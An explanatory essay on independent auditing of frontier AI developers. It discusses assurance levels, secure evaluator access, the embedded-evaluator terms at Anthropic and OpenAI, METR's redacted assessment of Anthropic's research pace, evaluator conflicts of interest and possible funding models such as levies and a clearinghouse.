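An audit is a structured check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can support. The proposed audits would cover misuse, information security, wider social effects such as addiction, and unintended behaviour, including errors caused by unreliable performance.

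| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides | Conclusions about a particular system, from an audit of limited length | The best of current practice; recommended as a starting point for leading AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
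| AAL-3 | Less again | Conclusions about all relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. A first-level auditor might accept the company's list of agents and test whether the monitor works on some of them. A second-level auditor could compare the list with internal records and ask employees whether any team runs unmonitored agents. Both audits would miss an agent that the company had deliberately removed from its records if employees kept quiet about it.

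That gap makes the top levels very hard to reach, and Brundage and colleagues consider them neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that nothing is missing. If a company handed over a log of its training runs, the auditor could confirm that every run in it took place. But to show that the log was complete, the auditor would need an independent account of what all the company's chips had been doing, and there may be hundreds of thousands of them. Covering a whole company continuously would also take many more qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues ask for research into making AI systems easier to audit and for rapid growth in the number of auditors.

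The scale grades the audit, not the developer's performance. An AAL-2 audit could establish, with more confidence than an AAL-1 audit, that a company's safeguards are bad.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model and the software around it, and users change their behaviour. They want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when a key condition fails. Auditors would periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, automatically monitor fast-changing parts such as the API, and start a new review after a release or a serious incident.

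The faults in Claude show both the need for this rule and a difficulty with it. If an auditor had finished testing Sonnet 4 on August 4, 2025, the first fault would have made the findings partly wrong the next day. But Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, so it could not have told the auditor that a condition had failed. Automatic expiry works only for changes the developer knows about. Somebody has to keep running the tests to catch other changes, and detecting small declines requires very large samples.

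### Giving access without leaks

Developers have reason to worry about giving outside evaluators white-box access, because an evaluator could copy the weights, as could anyone who broke into the evaluator's computers. Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for security reasons and evaluators lack the information to do good work.

The RUSI report distinguishes seven risks of giving evaluators access to a model. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from what the evaluator sees, tamper with it, or get around its safeguards. Evaluators could accidentally expose information, lose their passwords and keys, or still have access after the evaluation ends. Any of these might let someone turn the model into a weapon. The report rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure,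 and matches the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls. It assigns each control to the developer, the evaluator or both.

The controls follow familiar computer security principles. "Least privilege" means giving users only the permissions their task requires, and "assume breach" means designing a system as if an attacker had already got in. Other principles are to share as little data as possible, share it only with people who need it, and end access on a fixed date.

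For example, an evaluator may want to know whether a probe can predict a closed model's errors. The developer could let the evaluator run the probe on the developer's servers for two weeks, using an account that can read activations but cannot copy weights. The evaluator would leave with only a few AUC values, which can't be used to copy the model. This setup works for an evaluator who knows in advance what to measure, but much less well for an investigator, who may find something odd on the third day and need data that nobody thought to include.

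Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditor. But the auditor would then have to check that the summary had not left out anything important.

Evaluators need good security of their own. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). Attackers still stole one of METR's API keys in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The stolen key gave access only to public models, which limited the damage, as least privilege is meant to do.

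Google supported the RUSI project, and staff from leading AI companies joined the workshops behind it. The severity ratings reflect the judgement of the 39 experts involved, not a count of leaks. They are a reasonable starting point for a contract, but they don't measure how likely an evaluator is to lose a developer's data.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, although bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

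Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the information on the public's behalf and publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

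OpenAI set out its own arrangements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, and two organisations that build tools for examining AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

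If a company could veto evaluators' reports, readers would see only the favourable ones and never learn how many others there had been, much as they once saw only the best of many private scores on Arena. Without a veto, evaluators can publish an unfavourable conclusion even if the company removes some of the evidence.

OpenAI's terms give it more room to pressure assessors, depending on how it uses them. An agreed scope sets what assessors may examine, but one studying the monitoring system may find a problem in training that falls outside that scope. A request to delay publication is weaker than a right to delay it, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back may find it hard to refuse, and a two-month delay could push a finding past the next model's release. "Confidential information" could also cover most of what an embedded assessor sees, unless the contract defines it more narrowly.

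### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A week after the Anthropic announcement, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach would create meaningful oversight. METR gave part of the answer on November 5, when it published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. Any such speedup affects how much time there is to prepare for more capable models.

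According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

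Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Readers can see from these numbers that the headline figure depends a good deal on the method.

A rising index cannot show why progress sped up. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. An evaluator needs evidence from inside the company to support such a judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR could still share its highest-level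 conclusions freely.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is stronger here than it would be for most reliability results, because evidence about what speeds up research could help a competitor build its next model. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing that evidence could add to the danger. Companies should need far fewer redactions in an audit of everyday reliability.

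METR also describes Anthropic's right in this case as covering "any non-public information", much broader than the narrow redactions in the October announcement. The two descriptions may refer to different agreements, since METR started work two months before the announcement. A redaction can have a narrow purpose and still remove most of what a reader would want to see.

Access nevertheless let METR make a correction that nobody could have made from the public report alone. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible there that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of 2. METR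 calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration.

This factor measures something different from the one in METR's own assessment. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August figure compares the speed of research with and without AI help. METR's figure compares recent progress with an earlier period, and some of that difference has causes other than AI. The November estimate alone therefore does not show that the August statement was wrong. The evidence for that comes from the private report, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

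METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's statement that they had "not yet" crossed it was literally consistent with a factor of 1.97, but readers would take "not yet" to mean that the threshold was some way off.

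### What employees may tell evaluators

Interviews are useful only if employees can speak openly. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about whether they can. The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who said that talking to METR was part of the job, reported being told that the problem was how that communication was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had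 discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send a document that the agreement does not cover, or use a channel that the company forbids. A company can also enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose views it dislikes. To decide between these possibilities, an outsider would need to know what information was shared, how the rules applied to it, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases, none of which is public.

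Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who have read about them and are unsure what the rules allow have a good reason to say less to an evaluator. METR could come away from fifteen cautious interviews less well informed than from five frank ones, and it would have trouble noticing that employees were holding back. The agreements OpenAI announced a month later would protect against this if they stated in writing what staff may tell assessors and through which channels, and guaranteed that nobody would be penalized for an honest answer within those limits.

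### What a redacted report can support

In September 2026, after leading companies had promised to let evaluators in, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make sure the results would be useful. The title's distinction is sound, because access only gives an evaluator the chance to collect evidence. The method must be one that could have shown the claim to be false, and readers need to see enough of the evidence to judge whether the conclusion follows. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

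In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what researchers measured and which claims that measurement supports, as biologists do when they discuss a paper. Salaudeen and colleagues check benchmark claims in much the same way.

METR measured growth in an index of benchmark scores and drew a conclusion only about well-specified tasks. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, and much of a researcher's work is not well specified.

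Redaction can also leave readers with a biased sample of the evidence. Suppose an evaluator has ten pieces of evidence, six pointing to fast progress and four to slow progress. The company removes four of the six because they describe valuable research methods. Readers now see two pieces pointing to fast progress and four to slow progress, and could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Because the evaluator's conclusion draws on all ten pieces, readers of a heavily redacted report should give it more weight than their own impression of what is left.

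That requires trusting the evaluator's judgement, and METR had to use a lot of it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared the estimate of a doubled pace. Readers cannot see what the staff disagreed about, so they cannot tell which side they would have taken.

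Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is too much to ask of readers. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outside scientists have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants them to be able to judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. Publishing evidence would let companies learn from each other's safety work and let scientists outside the industry help set standards. It would also expose evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the company. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came close to this ideal, although it left out the prompts and code. The November assessment fell well short of it, for reasons mostly outside METR's control.

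A redacted report is still worth more if the evaluator may say how much the redactions matter. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether any findings depended heavily on what it removed. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It has made similar statements before:

| METR's work | What METR said about redactions |
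|---|---|
| Evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 | They removed details of the checklist and some longer extracts of reasoning, with no effect on the conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | There were five, and publishing the material would not have improved public understanding much |
| Risk report on four developers, early 2026 | They removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it |
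| Assessment of Anthropic's research pace, November 2026 | They removed a majority of the most informative evidence |

The statement about GPT-5 comes from METR's Lucas Sato, and those about the two reviews in early 2026 come from METR (2026) and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In the Opus 4.6 review, METR also checked the labels on the redactions and found that one of the four marked as intellectual property contained none, though the passage was commercially sensitive. Readers can check much less of the November report than of the earlier ones, but this does not show that Anthropic has become more secretive, because the November assessment dealt with a more sensitive subject. The missing evidence was not necessarily damaging either, since Anthropic's stated reason would apply equally to evidence favorable to the company.

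Some of this loss is avoidable. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. A company could also show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator, which would publish only whether it reached the same conclusion as the first. OpenAI already has four assessors under contract and could arrange this fairly easily, provided their agreed scopes overlap. Redactions could also expire. A research method that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and METR could then publish the evidence so that others could check its judgment.

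## What makes an evaluator independent, and who should pay?

Readers of a heavily redacted report have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so they need to know what might bias it. An evaluator is independent if it would reach and publish the same conclusions whether or not they suited the company. Nobody can observe this directly, so outsiders can only look at what the evaluator would lose by publishing an unwelcome result and what it has in common with the people it examines.

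### Four kinds of dependence

Money is the most familiar threat to an evaluator's independence. An evaluator has a reason to keep a developer happy if it earns much of its income from that developer or if its staff own the developer's shares. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

An evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. Evaluators with better evidence tend to depend more on future access, while someone who tests a public chatbot risks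 little more than an account. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes more generally that the evaluator with the best access may not be the most independent one.

A contract can protect an evaluator's access during a single review, but it is much harder to write one that guarantees the developer will invite the evaluator back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before the work begins, so that a developer can't restrict them when the evaluators find something worrying.

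Personal ties are the third kind. Miles Brundage, who helped devise the AI Assurance Levels, led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI before launching an auditing institute, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks its staff would probably have to step aside under the legal standard for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. These ties are hard to avoid, because people often learn how AI companies train and test their models by working at one.

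Finally, evaluators can depend on the same donors or share the same assumptions. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces funding for many evaluation groups to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that supports much of the work on catastrophic AI risks. Some of the billionaires behind the movement's charities have also invested in AI companies. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, that evaluators and company staff often share "similar schools of thought" about AI risks.

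Shared assumptions reduce the value of a second opinion. If three evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a fault, and they miss faults independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If they all have the same blind spot, that chance could be as high as 20%. A shared outlook also affects which questions evaluators ask. Kalkar and colleagues find that most plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. An evaluator could report honestly on cyberattack risks and never measure how often a chatbot gets drug doses wrong.

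### When the examined company pays

Suppose an examiner finds a problem and considers leaving it out of the report. Leaving it out pays if

q × F > p × L

where q is how much a favourable report raises the chance of keeping the client, F the value of the client's future business, p the chance that somebody exposes the omission, and L what the examiner would then lose. If a favourable report raises the chance of keeping the client from 50% to 90%, and the future business is worth $5 million, the omission is worth $2 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, only a loss of more than $40 million would make honesty the better deal. Plenty of examiners would be honest anyway, but lenient ones keep more clients, so a market that works this way favours them over time.

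Credit ratings are the standard example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities the banks were selling. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that failed to get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on these grades, including those for securities backed by risky mortgages. Those securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

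Shopping around distorts grades even if every agency is honest. If each of three agencies has a 10% chance of mistakenly grading a bad security AAA, and their mistakes are independent, a bank that asks all three has a 27% chance of getting at least one AAA. Investors see only the grade the bank chose to use, much as visitors to Arena saw only the version a provider chose to release.

There is also evidence that the agencies themselves favored their clients. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

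American companies choose and pay their financial auditors too. Until 2002 the accounting profession largely policed itself. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting and other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, reviews samples of auditors' work and can fine them. Public companies and broker-dealers fund the board through compulsory fees.

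The reform made auditors more likely to be caught and the consequences more serious, and the limits on consulting made each client less valuable to them. But companies still hire their own auditors, so an auditor can still lose a client over an unwelcome report. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. The American fees pay for the overseer, not the audits, so they are a weaker precedent for a common fund for AI evaluation than they first appear.

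### An experiment with assigned auditors

Duflo and colleagues tested such a change in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire auditors, who visited three times a year and measured emissions. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements alone would usually cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

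The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected half the plants in each region for a new system and left the other half to hire their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
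3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, many of them only just below it. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants risked the most from an accurate report.

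Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully where the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the inequality above, the repeated readings raised p, the better pay gave auditors more to lose, and q fell almost to zero because plants could no longer dismiss an auditor. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsified ten would have had an 89% chance of at least one being checked.

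Because the researchers introduced the four parts together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

Some measurements of AI would suit this design well. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests behind a published error rate, if the developer kept the same version of the model available. Much of embedded evaluators' work would be harder to repeat. METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic rested partly on interviews and on the staff's own judgement, so a second team could reach a different figure even if both teams were honest.

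### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. On September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatures. Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, founded and chairs the Forum. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and the heads of several evaluation groups, who would benefit if companies met the conditions.

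| Condition | What the signatories want | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings | A company could still choose its evaluator and pay a flat fee |
| Differing views | Companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with staff | Who selects the organisations |
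| Transparency | Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, through a time-limited process | "Intellectual property" could cover a great deal, and the time limit may apply only to the process, not to how long a passage stays secret |
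| Protection from retaliation | Companies do not punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have some protection from lawsuits and funding they can count on | What happens if a company simply doesn't invite an evaluator back |
| Access | Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior staff who assess comparable risks, and can talk to staff one on one | How outsiders could tell whether the access was really equal |

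The letter is not binding, and its signatories acknowledge that the list is incomplete. They want conditions like these to become standardised and enforced, and they point to AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the Forum published in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR used it for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce and SecureBio have also adopted it.

Under AEF-1, the company that provides the AI system may not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as evaluation staff also working for the company or its direct competitors. Kalkar and colleagues write that, under the rule on shares, people should not take part in evaluating the company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it.

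### Gaps in the standard

In a first essay, published on November 28, 2026, Bak-Coleman questioned whether the Forum's members were independent. The essay applied METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asked readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that charities with similar ties to the oil industry paid for the inspectors. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, which is the only reply Bak-Coleman mentions. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) followed from that reply and criticizes the AEF-1 standard itself.

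The best-supported criticism concerns employment. The question in the checklist is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

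- One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was talking to Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer was still "No".
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a risk report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist in that report did not mention the earlier job.
- A researcher who had advised OpenAI on persuasion risks, and had contributed to its safety report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of that model.

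The wording of AEF-1 supports Bak-Coleman's criticism of the checklist, but the general duty to disclose potential conflicts is broad enough to cover a job offer. METR seems to have read it that way, since it disclosed the job talks in the section of its own report that Bak-Coleman cites. A less careful evaluator, though, could fill in the checklist correctly and disclose nothing else. Adding a question about jobs, consulting and offers in the past four years would fix most of this problem.

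Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The Forum's letter is stricter and rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though it is unclear whether a minority stake would count as ownership.

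According to Bak-Coleman, the standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Its clauses on control, shares and employment apply to companies, evaluators and staff, but not to donors. A donor with $1 billion of a developer's shares would lose $10 million if a damaging report lowered the share price by 1%. This doesn't show that any donor has tried to influence a report, and many donors give to this field because they fear what AI companies might build. But readers can't weigh an interest they don't know about, and an evaluator could easily ask its major donors about their stakes and publish the answers.

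Disclosure rules can do little about the last of these gaps, future access. Bak-Coleman illustrates it with an invented evaluator who worries that he won't be invited back unless his report is glowing. Every embedded evaluator has this conflict, so disclosing it would not help readers tell one from another. The letter's ban on retaliation would cover the problem in principle, but a company can always give another reason for choosing someone else, such as cost or a need for different expertise. The remedy that worked in Gujarat was to stop plants from choosing their own auditors.

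METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This is some evidence against the harsher view that METR's ties make it useless as a check. Bak-Coleman could reply that the public can't be expected to judge evaluators by their occasional criticisms, since it never learns what they decided not to criticise.

### Who could pay

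Who pays for an evaluation is a separate question from who chooses the evaluator. American drug companies pay for a government agency to review their products but don't choose the reviewer. When a donor pays, the developer may still be free to choose the evaluator. The table compares six possible payers.

| Payer | Example or precedent | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Credit ratings, and many current AI evaluations | Quick to arrange, and the company that profits bears the cost | It usually chooses the evaluator too |
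| Philanthropy | Many nonprofit evaluators | The evaluator needs no money from the company | Donors can change their minds or hold shares in developers |
| Insurers | Liability cover priced with the help of evaluations | An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money | It cares only about losses it would have to pay for |
| Customers | Arena and Artificial Analysis | Buyers want accurate results | Useful details go only to those who pay |
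| Compulsory levy | US fees for overseeing auditors and reviewing drugs | No single company can stop the funding | It needs a law, and somebody has to distribute the money fairly |
| State | Government testing bodies | It can pay for tests that nobody else wants to fund | Budgets and priorities change with politics |

Philanthropy has filled much of the funding gap so far, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it too unpredictable and too small to support a large field. Under the plan, developers would pay into a common fund, starting with members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. An evaluator would then depend less on any one company, though the companies could still agree to stop paying.

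Meta voluntarily funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board for six years, so it could not take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. But according to Kalkar and colleagues, the board still relies entirely on Meta to top up the trust. An evaluator funded this way would become less secure as the trust ran down.

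Insurers have an incentive to avoid lenient evaluations, which would cost them money. They would pay for tests of errors that lead to claims, such as a harmful medical answer, but have little reason to study errors that waste everyone's time without giving anyone grounds to sue. They may also keep good data to themselves so they can set better prices than their rivals. Insurers can also have ties to the small group of existing evaluators. For example, Rajiv Dattani, co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sits on METR's board and used to be METR's chief operating officer.

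Under a levy, developers pay for evaluation but someone else chooses the evaluator. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but the agency decides whether a drug is safe. A levy for AI evaluation could be small by the industry's standards. At 0.1% of annual revenue, it would raise $500,000 from a company with revenue of $500 million, and far more from the largest developers.

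Laws that require independent audits can still let developers choose the auditors they pay. From January 2028, for example, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission their own independent audits and publish summaries, as MINT Research reports.

### The proposed clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a way to take that choice away from developers. The clearinghouse would be a federal body whose main jobs would be to accredit auditing firms that met minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an accredited firm to each audit. It would also be intended to give new auditing firms a steady source of work.

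This would largely stop developers from shopping around for evaluators. A firm that wrote a harsh report on one developer could still expect work from the clearinghouse, possibly at the same developer, because its next contract would depend much more on the clearinghouse's opinion of its work than on the developer's.

The fund's weakness is that developers opt in, so one that disliked its audits could leave and take its fees with it. If a few large companies provided most of the money, every auditor would have some reason not to drive one of them away. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want a law that makes companies pay into a similar fund, with a separately governed administrator to select and pay the evaluators. Companies could object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but they could not pick a replacement. Part of the money would go into a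 reserve for repeating evaluations, much like the repeated readings in Gujarat, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block the repeats. Two of the paper's authors belong to a company that evaluates AI, and all four belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they have an interest in such a fund. Their design still follows the experimental evidence more closely than the opt-in version does.

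An assigned auditor would still need the developer's cooperation, and a company that can't choose its auditor may show the auditor less. Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting auditors report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information. Political pressure is another risk. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight would be exposed to the same influence when it decided whom to accredit.

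A clearinghouse would not increase the number of experts either. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and overlapping heavily with company staff and the evaluators companies already hire. Demand may soon grow quickly, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). If only four organisations could examine how a developer trains its models, random assignment would only rotate the work among those four. A strict four-year rule on past employment could reduce that number further.

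In Gujarat, the same auditors reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so even a small pool of evaluators with awkward histories can produce better reports. But assigning evaluators through a clearinghouse doesn't address shared assumptions, since every evaluator it could send might have the same blind spot. Kalkar and colleagues propose using part of their fund for grants to newcomers and slipping test cases with known answers into evaluators' routine work to see who does it well.

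The shortage is also less severe for testing everyday reliability than for examining a developer's inner workings. A pharmacist can mark a chatbot's answers about drug doses without having worked at an AI company, and a statistician can decide how many answers the test needs. Such tests mostly use the public product, so the evaluators don't need a developer's invitation.

Someone still has to choose what the auditors examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 concern catastrophic risks,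 so a hospital could not learn from them how often a model gets drug doses wrong, even if a clearinghouse assigned every auditor at random and paid them all from a common fund.

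## Should governments hold the measurements?

A levy or a clearinghouse would leave the measuring to private evaluators. A government could instead run the tests itself, keep the questions and records, and announce the verdicts, or it could let others run the tests and require them to hand over the results. The United States, the European Union and Britain have begun to do some of this, mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks and rarely for everyday errors.

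### The case for and against public custody

A government's main advantage is legal power. METR needed an invitation to see Anthropic's internal records, but a state can fine a company that refuses access, so its examiners have less to lose by writing a harsh report. A state can also act on the findings by taking a model off the market, which no private evaluator could do. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by putting export controls on them. Officials then worked with Anthropic on security before the models became available.

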